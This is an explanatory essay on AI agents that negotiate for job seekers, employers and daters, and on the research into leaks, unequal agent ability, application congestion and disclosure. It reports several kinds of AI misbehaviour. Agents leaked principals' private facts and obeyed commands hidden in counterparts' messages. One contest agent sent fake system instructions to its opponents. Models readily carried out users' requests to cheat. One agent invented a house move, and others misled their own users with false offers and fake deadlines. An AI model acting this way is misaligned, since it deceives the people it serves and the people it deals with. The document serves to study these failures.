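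A simple rule-based agent won 70% of the best possible gain on average. When Liu made it state its limit in one sentence and changed nothing else, it won nothing beyond that limit. For two language models, adding such a sentence cut the gain by 30 to 32 percentage points, counting only negotiations that still reached a deal and in which the model hadn't already revealed its limit.

These losses are probably close to the worst case, because the scripted counterpart exploited every leak. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, the agents that knew the other side's limit failed to use it. An experienced recruiter, or ordinary software programmed to hold out, would be more dangerous than another chatbot.

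In Liu's tests, 48% of the agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The best model reached the right outcome without a breach 75% of the time, compared with 92% for the rule-based agent. Liu didn't test the most capable commercial models and turned off or limited the models' reasoning, so current products may do better. Liu also didn't score false claims to the counterpart, so an agent could invent a rival offer and still count as faithful.

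Some leaks happened because the counterpart asked for the information. When the counterpart used a pretext to request a private fact or the limit, models complied 2–56% of the time. They obeyed commands hidden in the counterpart's messages 5–57% of the time. One agent gave out a passport number and home address after a fake "compliance check".

Telling an agent that something is secret helps only partly. *MAGPIE* (2025) told models that they would be penalized for revealing a fact, then simply asked for it. GPT-4o revealed it in 5.7% of cases and Llama-70B in 82.5%. These are older models, but the results show how differently systems can behave when given the same instruction. A later version of *MAGPIE* (2025) also counts a harmful hint as a partial leak.

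Liu tried several remedies on one model. A checklist of fiduciary duties made no significant difference. Stricter instructions reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. Code blocked unauthorised agreements but couldn't stop leaks, because it didn't read the messages.

It might be safer not to give the model the limit. Ordinary code could store the $100,000 figure and pass the model only the offers it may make or accept. The model then couldn't state the number, although a patient counterpart might still work it out from the pattern of offers.

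### People who let the agent cheat for them

The principal may also want the agent to lie. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how delegation affects people's honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a 6 every time paid best. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

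| How people reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People could turn the dial towards profit without explicitly telling the machine to lie. A principal who tells an agent only to "get me the best salary" has a similar excuse. OpenAI's requirement that permission to lie be explicit could therefore reduce lying as well as settle who is responsible, because a candidate who has to write "invent another offer" may decide not to.

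Ordinary written instructions had a smaller effect than the dial. When participants wrote to an agent in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but they did ask machines slightly more in a second task about declaring income for tax.

The agents' responses differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests to cheat fully, even though the researchers paid them to comply. Across four language models, the rate was about 95% for die rolls and 60% for taxes. An AI agent acting for a job candidate may therefore be more willing than a human friend to lie to an employer when asked.

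Warnings reduced this, but a general reminder about honesty had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. The most reliable method was to end the user's instructions with a flat prohibition on misreporting the rolls. For a job agent, the equivalent might be "never claim an offer the candidate doesn't have". Köbis and colleagues think such specific warnings are hard to use widely, because somebody has to write one for every kind of lie. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so providers would need to repeat the test on newer ones.

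Competition could make the problem worse. In another of their experiments, people who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones. A provider that refuses to bluff may lose customers to one that bluffs, unless the same rules apply to both.

### Asking every lawful question

People can reveal a secret by asking a question. A candidate who asks about maternity leave may make an employer suspect that she plans to have a child, so she may take the job without asking what leave it offers.

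Shahidi and colleagues propose that both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every question the law allows, with no penalty for asking. Each agent would then report only the relevant answers to its principal. A candidate could learn about maternity leave without the employer inferring anything from the question, because every candidate's agent would have asked it.

Suppose 20 of 100 applicants care about maternity leave. Without the commitment, 12 of them ask about it, along with 3 of the other 80, so an applicant who asks has an 80% chance of being one of the 20. If all 100 applicants' agents ask, the chance stays at 20%.

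The protection weakens if only some people join. If 40 applicants use such agents and all 20 interested applicants are among them, an employer can infer from the question that an applicant has a 50% chance of being interested. A platform could fix this by making the questions standard for everyone, but it would also have to stop employers from favouring applicants who stay outside the system.

Follow-up questions are harder to hide, because the standard list can't contain every lawful question anyone might think of. It may include the length of maternity leave but not whether someone could take it six months after starting. A candidate who asks that, or tries to bargain for an extra month, reveals her interest again.

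The candidate's agent also needs to know which answers matter to her, so it knows the fact she wants to hide. It could reveal that fact to an employer's agent that keeps asking, as many models in Liu's experiment revealed private facts. If one provider runs both agents, the record of which answers the candidate received could also reveal it. Employers might also learn it without a leak. Shahidi and colleagues warn elsewhere that companies could infer a pregnancy from vitamin purchases or late-night browsing and use it to offer a lower salary.

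The commitment could also work against the candidate, because the employer's agent would ask every lawful question too. Where the law lets employers ask about minimum salaries, each candidate would have to answer, refuse or lie. If most answered, anyone who refused would stand out. Limiting reports to "relevant" answers wouldn't help much, since an employer would find a low minimum relevant. A promise to ask a question also doesn't give anyone a reason to answer it truthfully, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem remains.

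It would therefore make sense to limit the scheme to facts about the job, such as leave, hours and sick pay, and exclude facts about the candidate. The candidate's agent could ask for the written policy instead of trusting the other agent's summary. An employer could provide much of the same protection more simply by putting its leave policy in every job advertisement, so that nobody has to ask. Agents would then mainly need to ask about policies the employer hadn't thought to publish.

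## Who loses when agents of unequal ability negotiate?

An agent can keep every secret and tell no lies, and still get its principal a poor deal because the other side's agent bargains better. More capable models usually cost more, so large employers and well-off job seekers are more likely to have them. The most direct evidence of what having a weaker agent costs people comes from a second-hand market that Anthropic ran among its staff.

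### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals on the messaging service Slack, without asking anyone to approve a sale.

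Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one would count.

The one that counted was an all-Opus market. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in their things and swapped them. So nobody really lost money to a better model. The losses described below come from the two mixed markets, whose deals Anthropic never carried out. (Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* spreads the 186 deals over all four markets, but together the four produced 782.)

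The agents had little information. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a recent house move to explain a delay. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The made-up move did no harm here, but a landlord who read about it in a message from an applicant's agent might reasonably wonder why the applicant was moving again.

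### What the better model was worth

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher, but this could be luck |

The average price was $20.05, so each price effect is about an eighth of that. Some gaps were much wider. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

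These estimates may slightly overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because Opus agents may also have found keener buyers. Applying them to salaries would also be a mistake, because most employers and many candidates have a fair idea of what a job pays, whereas nobody knows the going rate for a broken bike.

If both sides upgrade, their gains mostly cancel out. A seller who switches to Opus raises the price by $2.68 and a buyer who switches lowers it by $2.45, so the price ends up 23 cents higher and both people pay for a better model. Yet each has a reason to upgrade whatever the other does. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) treat agent design as a game of this general kind, in which each player's best choice can leave the group worse off, and argue for a mediator to change the incentives.

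### Could people tell?

Afterwards, participants rated each deal's fairness on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise they are losing out.

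That seems likely, but the survey is weaker evidence for it than it appears. With only 28 people, a test would usually miss a preference for Opus even if 60% of all users had one. Someone may also have had a good reason to prefer Haiku's results, such as getting a book they wanted at a slightly worse price. If one end of the fairness scale meant that a deal favored the seller and the other that it favored the buyer, a Haiku user's bad sales and bad purchases would cancel out in the average.

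On the other hand, these participants had more information than an ordinary user would, because they saw the results of all four markets. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 normally sees only that price. A candidate whose agent accepts $104,000 can't see that another agent would have got $110,000.

The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents and were trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want coworkers to think of him as a haggler. People might watch their agents more closely when a year's rent is at stake, but a landlord's agent might also push harder than a colleague's.

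### Money moved and deals lost

Suppose again that a candidate would accept $100,000 and an employer would pay $120,000. If the candidate's agent settles for $104,000 when a better one would have got $110,000, the candidate loses $6,000 and the employer gains it. If the agent demands too much and the talks fail, the two sides lose the $20,000 gain they would have shared. The agent could also accept $97,000, which leaves the candidate $3,000 worse off than with no deal.

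A regulator who cared only about total gains would worry about collapsed talks and ignore the $6,000, but a loyal agent has to care about both. The $6,000 matters for fairness if the same people keep losing it, which would tend to happen when some people have worse agents than others.

The price effects in Project Deal only moved money between buyers and sellers. The two deals that each Haiku user missed may also have been transfers rather than lost gains, because a buyer who fails to agree with a Haiku agent can buy from somebody else. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, and the other three markets averaged about 199. Unless the second all-Opus market was unusually busy, adding weaker agents didn't reduce the number of deals, so the deals Haiku users missed probably went to other people. Similarly, if a clumsy agent loses a candidate a job, another candidate will often get it,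 and the employer loses only the difference in value between the two.

### Do newer models close the gap?

An earlier experiment found both kinds of loss. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, houses and electronic devices, with each model facing every other as both buyer and seller. When three weak models bargained against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest, they paid 1–2% more as buyers than DeepSeek-R1 did and got 7–14% less as sellers. These are percentages of the price, so a seller's profit can fall by a much larger percentage. If an item's cost is 80% of its price, a 14% price cut removes 70% of the profit.

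The weakest models also ignored their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its principal's budget in about 12% of cases. Several buyers' agents revealed that they had a large budget and then paid more than the shop price. o3 got the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average.

Those nine models are now old. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations with nine models, most of them newer. The buyer knew how well the product was likely to sell, and the seller didn't. The table shows the results when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini bargained with each other and with copies of themselves.

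| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Buyer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |

The better model got more in either role, as in Project Deal. Every mixed pair reached a deal, and the total gain was about the same as when both sides used the same model, so the difference in ability only shifted money from the weaker model's side to the stronger model's side.

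The weakest group of models also accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the best. Almost all of these came from two models that don't reason step by step before answering. A provider can prevent such contracts, whichever model it uses, with a few lines of code that reject any offer below the principal's minimum.

Paying for a top model doesn't guarantee a good bargainer, though. When Liang and Xu set the three companies' best models against each other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67% of the gain as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller, although it was good at reaching efficient contracts. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models, and 12 of them captured more as sellers than as buyers, while closing slightly fewer deals. A provider therefore needs to test its agents in the role they will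 play.

Being in a hurry mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from delay. In the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the buyer was impatient to about 67% when the seller was. Changing the models moved the buyer's share by only about 17 points. So a tenant who has to move by Friday may lose more if the landlord's agent is told about the deadline than if it runs on a better model.

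### The same model with better instructions

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After allowing for this, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be luck. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

In other experiments, instructions mattered a great deal. In a competition run from MIT, people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that all used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the agents held more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

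Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found that agents told to be friendly and sympathetic reached more deals but got less from each one. Dominant agents got more when they reached a deal. One agent, told to use "ruthless tactics" and care only about winning, drove so many others away that it did badly for itself too. But walking away only protects someone who has another option. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, accepts that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives (Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). A candidate with no other offers may have to put up with a ruthless employer's agent.

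Hard bargaining can also work well when a rejected offer does the bargainer little harm. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* that custom-built programs making aggressive proposals gained the most, even though other players often rejected those proposals.

Expert knowledge helped in the MIT competition. The overall winner's instructions made the agent work through its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before it bargained. It reached a deal 81% of the time and still got more for itself than most agents did. Another agent sent messages disguised as system instructions, asking its opponents to list their opening, middle and final offers. Its designer worked for a company that sells AI negotiation services, so a rival with no such experience was at a disadvantage even though both used the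 same model.

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra tested how much a negotiation's outcome depends on the person instructing the agent. Participants wrote one strategy for buying a used Toyota Camry and another for selling it. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they were bargaining over the $4,000 difference. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned larger bonuses if their agents did better.

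*Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that principals' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, and the wording of their instructions explained about 63%. Using a better model made little difference. The agents knew nothing about their principals' gender or personality, yet both helped predict the agents' results, sometimes in the opposite direction from bargaining in person. Results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. The paper calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests it could become a new source of inequality.

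Project Deal seems to contradict this, since the model mattered there and the instructions hardly did. This may be because Claude interviewed its users and wrote the instructions from their answers, so they didn't have to write a strategy themselves. If so, a good interview could protect people who are bad at instructing software, and a provider could offer one to everyone at little cost.

### Giving both sides equal agents

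A company that runs agents for both candidates and employers could use the same model for both. This would remove the kind of gap that Haiku users faced, but it wouldn't guarantee an equal split. When Liang and Xu had Qwen3-Max bargain with itself, the buyer got 91% of the gain, compared with 38% when GPT-5.2 was on both sides. The company would have to measure the split and adjust the agents' instructions until neither role had a built-in advantage.

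When the agents come from different companies, nobody can make them equally capable. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a proposal to certify agents' abilities so that they deal only with agents of similar ability, but it does not predict an easy solution. Certification could work for buying a bike, but in hiring it would keep candidates with cheap agents away from employers with expensive ones. Missing out on the job would leave those candidates far worse off than a slightly lower salary would.

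A minimum standard would avoid this. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, consider guaranteeing everyone an agent good enough to be useful, either from the government or through subsidies for private ones. They also warn that relying on a single government-backed supplier could weaken competition. The evidence on loss-making contracts suggests that the standard might start by requiring that an agent never accept a ruinous contract, because this matters more than winning a slightly larger share of the gain.

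### Disclosure and audits

Telling users how well their agent bargains would be more useful than telling them which model it is, though naming the model would be easy. Few people know what "Haiku" implies, and Qwen3-Max's results show that a model's general ability can be a poor guide to its bargaining. A notice could say, "In tests against the agent this employer uses, our free agent won 35% of the available gain and our paid agent won 38%." A candidate could then decide whether the upgrade was worth the price, or choose to bargain in person.

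A provider can produce these figures, but users can't. It could use the design of Anthropic's four parallel markets for an audit, rerunning a sample of real negotiations with the stronger model in place of the weaker one and comparing the salaries. If the counterpart is another company's agent, the provider would need a realistic substitute for it. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking the gap between free and premium agents on standard tasks, and how many people at each income level use agents.

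An audit should measure how often negotiations fail as well as the prices agreed, because an agent can raise the average salary it negotiates by rejecting every modest offer. It should also compare results across groups of users, since the same model can get better deals for people who write better instructions.

### Asking the user first

Participants in Project Deal couldn't stop a bad sale, and Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. Requiring approval could help, but how much depends on what the user does when asked to approve a sale.

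In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models play seven bargaining games, with and without a simulated user on one side. An agent whose user took an active part won 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7% if the user spoke up only at the start, and it disappeared if the user only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you". People who approve everything by reflex would therefore gain little from being asked for input.

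When a user was present, agents also misled or pressured that user in 14.3% of games. One reported that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48, and another invented a two-minute deadline. A user can guard against this only if the service shows the counterpart's actual messages as well as the agent's summary.

Users can also overrule good advice. In a trading game in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), the AI's proposals created more total gain than people's own, but users who could edit or ignore the AI's proposals lost part of that benefit. User approval may also favour people with more time. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the biggest gains came in games where one side's gain was the other's loss, and only one side had a user. An employer with a full-time recruiter can participate actively in every negotiation, while a candidate working two jobs may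 just press "accept".

Most people could probably get much of the protection without supervising every message if they had a thorough conversation at the start and made a clear decision at the end, with the final offer in writing.

### Fixed terms instead of haggling

Having a better negotiating agent is no advantage when prices are fixed. Most online shops already work this way, as Practical Ecommerce points out. An employer could do the same by publishing one salary for a job and refusing to negotiate.

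A fixed salary prevents some worthwhile deals. In the earlier market, the candidate's minimum and the employer's maximum are each equally likely to be anything from $100,000 to $140,000. If the salary is fixed at $120,000, half of candidates would accept it and half of employers would pay it, so a quarter of pairs make a deal. In those pairs, the candidate's minimum averages $110,000 and the employer's maximum averages $130,000, so the average gain is $20,000. Averaged over all pairs, the gain is $5,000 per pair, or 75% of the possible $6,667. The best bargaining procedure achieves 84%, but only if both sides play it perfectly. Giving up nine percentage points so that agent quality doesn't affect pay might be a reasonable trade.

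But how the gain is split depends on who sets the salary. If each employer posts the salary that suits it best, one that would pay up to $120,000 will offer $110,000, halfway between the lowest possible minimum and its own limit. The total gain is again 75% of what is possible, but employers get two-thirds of it, compared with half at the common salary of $120,000.

Fixed terms also don't determine who is chosen in a matching market, so a better agent can still help its candidate by writing a better application.

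### People already hire unequal lawyers

Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that rich people already hire better lawyers and brokers, and that societies mostly tolerate it. Many job seekers and tenants have nobody to bargain for them, so even a weak agent might be an improvement. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could reduce the power that online platforms have over their users, but leaves open whether unequal agents would be worse than existing inequalities. Project Deal can't settle that question, because it compared two agents with each other and not with people bargaining for themselves.

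One reply is that someone who hires a cheap lawyer at least knows it, whereas people in Project Deal apparently couldn't tell that they had the weaker agent. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't fully distinguish agents from lawyers, because most clients can't judge a lawyer's work either and rely on licences, reputations and fees as rough guides.

A better reason to expect more of agents is that their quality is much easier to measure and change. A provider can rerun a salary negotiation overnight with a different model and see what its user lost, whereas nobody can rerun a divorce with a different lawyer. If the same provider also runs the employer's agent, it has decided how good each side's agent will be. If it tells neither side, it can hardly defend the gap by saying that some agents are better than others, just as a law firm couldn't if it secretly gave one client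 its best partner and the opposing client a trainee.

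## What is owed to the people an agent contacts?

The employers and candidates in the salary examples had already agreed to negotiate. Before that can happen, an agent has to approach someone, who may not want to hear from it. That person didn't choose the agent, and its message takes up their time even if nothing comes of it. If the agent writes to 200 people to find its principal one match, it does this to 199 others.

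### Sending an agent and hearing from one

Many people would like an agent to do their messaging but wouldn't welcome messages from someone else's agent. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two attitudes in a survey of 2,617 users of the dating app Fledge.Love. The users saw mock-ups of an agent that would message their matches, then said how they would feel if it talked with a potential partner while they were away and how they would feel if somebody else's agent responded to them.

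About 41% were keener on sending their own agent than on engaging with another person's, and only 2% preferred the reverse. The largest single group, 36%, rejected both.

The researchers then used all seven of the survey's attitude questions to place each person on two scales, one for willingness to send an agent and one for willingness to receive messages from one. In their model, the chance that someone gives at least a lukewarm yes to a question is

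1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the person's willingness, with 0 as the average, *b* is how much willingness a positive answer requires, and *a* is how sharply the question separates keen people from reluctant ones. For sending an agent, *b* is −0.38 and *a* is 4.20, so an average user has an 83% chance of saying at least "I might try it". For engaging with someone else's agent, *b* is 0.32 and *a* is 2.82, so the chance is 29%.

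Users' willingness to try their own agent is closely related to their willingness to engage with an agent that contacts them, with a correlation of 0.92, but a model that separates the two fits the answers better than one that combines them. About a quarter of users belong to a group in which 98% would or might try their own agent, but only 10% would fully engage with an agent that contacted them.

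Across all users, the average chance of a definite yes in the model is 38% for sending an agent and 11.6% for engaging with one. If the app paired people at random, the chance that one would definitely send an agent and the other would definitely engage with it would be 0.38 × 0.116, or about 4.4%. Counting each "might" as half a yes raises this to 12.8%. The table gives both figures for several possible rules.

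| Rule | Pairs in which one sends an agent and the other welcomes it | Agent contacts that are welcome |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 4.4–12.8% | 11.6–25.6% |
| Men's agents contact women | 3.5–11.4% | 8.4–21.3% |
| Women's agents contact men | 4.2–12.2% | 13.4–27.9% |
| Only people willing to engage with an agent may send one | 2.0–4.6% | 11.6–25.6% |
| Agents contact only the most receptive quarter | 3.7–8.0% | 39.4–64.0% |

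Women were less willing than men both to send agents and to hear from them. Most agent messages would therefore probably go from men to women, who want them less.

The reciprocity rule in the fourth row would exclude 65% of the people who want to send an agent, and it wouldn't make the remaining messages any more welcome because it doesn't change who gets them. Contacting only receptive people works much better, and would produce about 84% of the welcome conversations with a quarter of the contacts, on the stricter count. Leshchikova and colleagues also checked that they could identify who was receptive without using people's answers to the question about engaging with an agent. In that test, 38% of the quarter that the model rated most receptive would fully engage, compared with none of the least receptive quarter.

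But if senders kept sending as many messages as before, that quarter would each get four times as many. Receptive users were also more likely to be upset about matches that had gone nowhere, and the app would be directing its agents towards them.

These figures describe what people said about mock-ups, and people may behave differently when a real agent writes to them. The respondents were volunteers from one app, and 2,385 of them answered in Russian, so the exact percentages may not apply to other apps or countries. Two of the four researchers work for a company, Fleamily. The two main questions were also worded differently, which could account for part of the gap but seems unlikely to explain a 19-to-1 imbalance in individual answers.

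### When an approach costs nothing

Even people who don't mind hearing from agents can read only so many messages. Suppose 1,000 job seekers apply for 100 jobs, and each employer can carefully read 50 applications. If each job seeker sends five, each employer gets 50 and reads them all.

Suppose one job seeker has an agent that sends ten applications instead of five. Employers read nearly all of them, so that person's chances almost double. If everyone does the same, each employer gets 100 applications and reads half, so each job seeker again has only five read, and the extra applications went to jobs that people wanted less. But a job seeker who goes back to sending five would have only two or three read. An agent loyal to one person therefore has good reason to keep sending ten, even though all the job seekers would be better off if they all sent fewer.

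Congestion occurs when people receive more approaches than they can properly consider. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short pieces of work. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 63 afterwards. An application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level, while the share of jobs that employers filled hardly changed.

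AI probably isn't responsible for all of the increase in applications. Much of it came from more people applying, since the average worker's applications rose only from about 10 to 13. Applications on LinkedIn also rose, by more than 45% in a year, and reached an average of 11,000 a minute in June 2025, according to Paoli (2025), in *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’*.

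Employers can waste job seekers' time in the same way. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) describes an experiment in which an online labour market offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job advertisement. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they made no more hires. Many of the extra advertisements came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the AI-assisted advertisements were vaguer. An earlier version, *More, but Worse* (2024), counted 106,565 additional applications to the advertisements of employers offered AI. The losses per advertisement, mainly from job seekers' wasted time, were six times what the employers saved.

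Easier contact can also change what receivers want. Bagga and Mann (2026) argue in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* that when people can reach employers more easily, firms become choosier and leave jobs open for longer.

### When a good letter stops meaning much

An employer with 63 applications needs some way to decide which to take seriously. A letter written for the particular job used to help. It was what economists call a costly signal, because writing it took effort that few people would make for a job they didn't want or couldn't do.

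Galdin and Silbert measured how closely applications were tailored to each job. Before AI writing tools spread, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. After the tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

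To estimate how this could affect hiring, they simulated the earlier market without written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers, who tended to charge more, could no longer show employers their ability in writing. Employers were slightly better off overall, since lower wages made up for weaker hires. The simulation is more extreme than what has happened, because real employers still learn something from applications.

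Evidence from the same platform suggests employers have also looked for other signs. Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%, while the link between a worker's reputation on the platform and a reply rose by 22%. This shift may make it harder for newcomers to get started, since they have no such reputation. Letters written without the tool lost value too. Someone who still spends half an hour on a letter therefore loses out because other people use AI, as the employer can't tell the difference. But the paper found no change in total hiring or in wages after the tool arrived.

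Some writing help is good for both sides. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a trial with nearly half a million job seekers in which help with résumé writing raised the chance of being hired by 8%, with no evidence that employers lost a useful signal. That tool corrected and clarified what people had written, whereas the Freelancer.com tool wrote the whole letter. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* offers a more general explanation, that the effect depends on whether experts or non-experts gain more from AI. Employers learn less if AI mainly helps weak candidates sound like strong ones, and more if it mainly helps strong candidates who write badly.

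An employer also owes something to the applicants it asks for letters. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) model applicants who differ in real ability and in how easily they can make themselves look good on paper. As applicants differ more in how easily they can do this, a good letter becomes weaker evidence of ability, until the best policy is to choose almost entirely on qualifications and work history. Requiring letters from everyone then makes applicants do extra work without improving the hires.

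But choosing on experience alone shuts out capable people who have little of it. Qian and Yu would hire people with strong records directly and let some of the others submit an optional written task, judged to a high standard. Their model assumes that, among people with similar records, skill at producing polished applications is unrelated to ability, which may not hold for jobs that involve writing or using AI. Still, an employer that no longer learns anything from cover letters should stop asking for them.

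### Making approaches scarce again

One remedy is to give everyone a few special signals of interest, which stay scarce even when an agent can write a thousand warm letters. The economists Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle tested this on a Korean dating site, where most participants could attach a virtual rose to only two of their proposals. A rose made the recipient more likely to accept. The American Economic Association lets new economists on the job market send two signals of interest to employers.

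An agent needs to understand its principal well to use signals like these. If it has only two, sending one to the wrong employer hurts the principal much more than sending an extra application would, so the agent should ask the principal before using them.

A platform can also cap the total number of messages. According to Cui and colleagues, Freelancer.com allows free members six bids a month, members who pay $4.99 get 50, and those who pay $8.95 get 100. Yet the average job in their data attracted about 51 bids. The $8.95 plan comes to about nine cents a bid, which is unlikely to deter anyone from bidding. It was also the cheapest plan that included the AI writing tool, so the platform sold more bids together with a way to write them faster.

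A tighter cap would protect employers but would hurt candidates who are often rejected. Suppose a cap allows 20 applications. A candidate with a 20% chance each time is almost certain to get at least one offer, while a candidate with a 2% chance has about a one-in-three chance of getting any. Each application should be more likely to succeed in a less crowded market, but the second candidate still loses more from the cap.

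Fees have a similar problem. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms may start charging for each post or limiting how many each person can make, on the principle that senders should pay for the costs they impose on others. If an application takes two minutes of a recruiter's time, at $30 an hour, that cost is $1. A $1 fee would discourage an agent from sending 1,000 careless applications, but it would be harder on someone who has been out of work for a year than on someone with a job. A platform could refund the fee whenever the employer judges the application serious, but it would have to stop employers from keeping the fees by rejecting everyone. A fixed free allowance treats rich and poor senders alike, so it seems a better starting point than a fee.

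Neither caps nor fees work if one person can open ten accounts, so Shahidi and colleagues link these limits to identity checks. Such checks could confirm that each sender is one real person without necessarily telling the recipient who that person is.

A rule that applies to everyone also removes a conflict for the agents. Under a shared limit of ten applications, an agent can loyally choose the best ten without putting its client at a disadvantage to candidates whose agents send 500. A provider with clients on both sides has its own reason to set such a limit, since its candidates' agents are crowding the inboxes of the employers it serves.

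### Must an agent say what it is?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they're interacting directly with one, unless this is obvious. The moral argument for disclosure is that people can't decline to deal with an agent if they don't know it is one. In the dating survey, roughly six in ten users gave no sign that they would engage with another person's agent. If agents posed as their principals, many of these users would end up in conversations they would have refused. Leshchikova and colleagues argue for mandatory disclosure on these grounds.

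The most obvious objection to disclosure is that it drives people away. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers, in which participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that AI would do the matching. But if that many people would leave on learning a fact, it clearly matters to them, and hiding it keeps them in the market by keeping them ignorant.

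Disclosure doesn't always put people off. In a large trial of interviews for customer service jobs in the Philippines, the AI interviewer said at the start of each call that it was an AI, and 70% of the applicants who gave feedback had a positive experience, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But those applicants had a chance of getting a job, while a dating-app user who discovers that they spent three days flirting with software has gained nothing for their time.

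Labeling a message "AI" gives the recipient little information, because it could mean that a person used a chatbot to fix their grammar or that an agent wrote to 140 strangers overnight. The recipient mostly needs to know whether a person has looked at their profile and wants to meet them. A useful label might read "Written with AI and approved by Daniel" or "Sent by Daniel's agent, and Daniel hasn't seen your profile yet". The second would get fewer replies, but the people who replied would know that Daniel hadn't yet seen their profiles.

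Labels could also restore some value to letters that people write themselves. Recruiters in *Labor market signals* (2026) placed more value on high-quality human-written letters once they learned that applicants were using AI. But people would then have a reason to lie about using AI, and employers can't reliably detect AI writing. A platform that runs the agent can label the agent's messages automatically because it knows which ones the agent sent, but it can't do this for text that a user pastes in from another chatbot.

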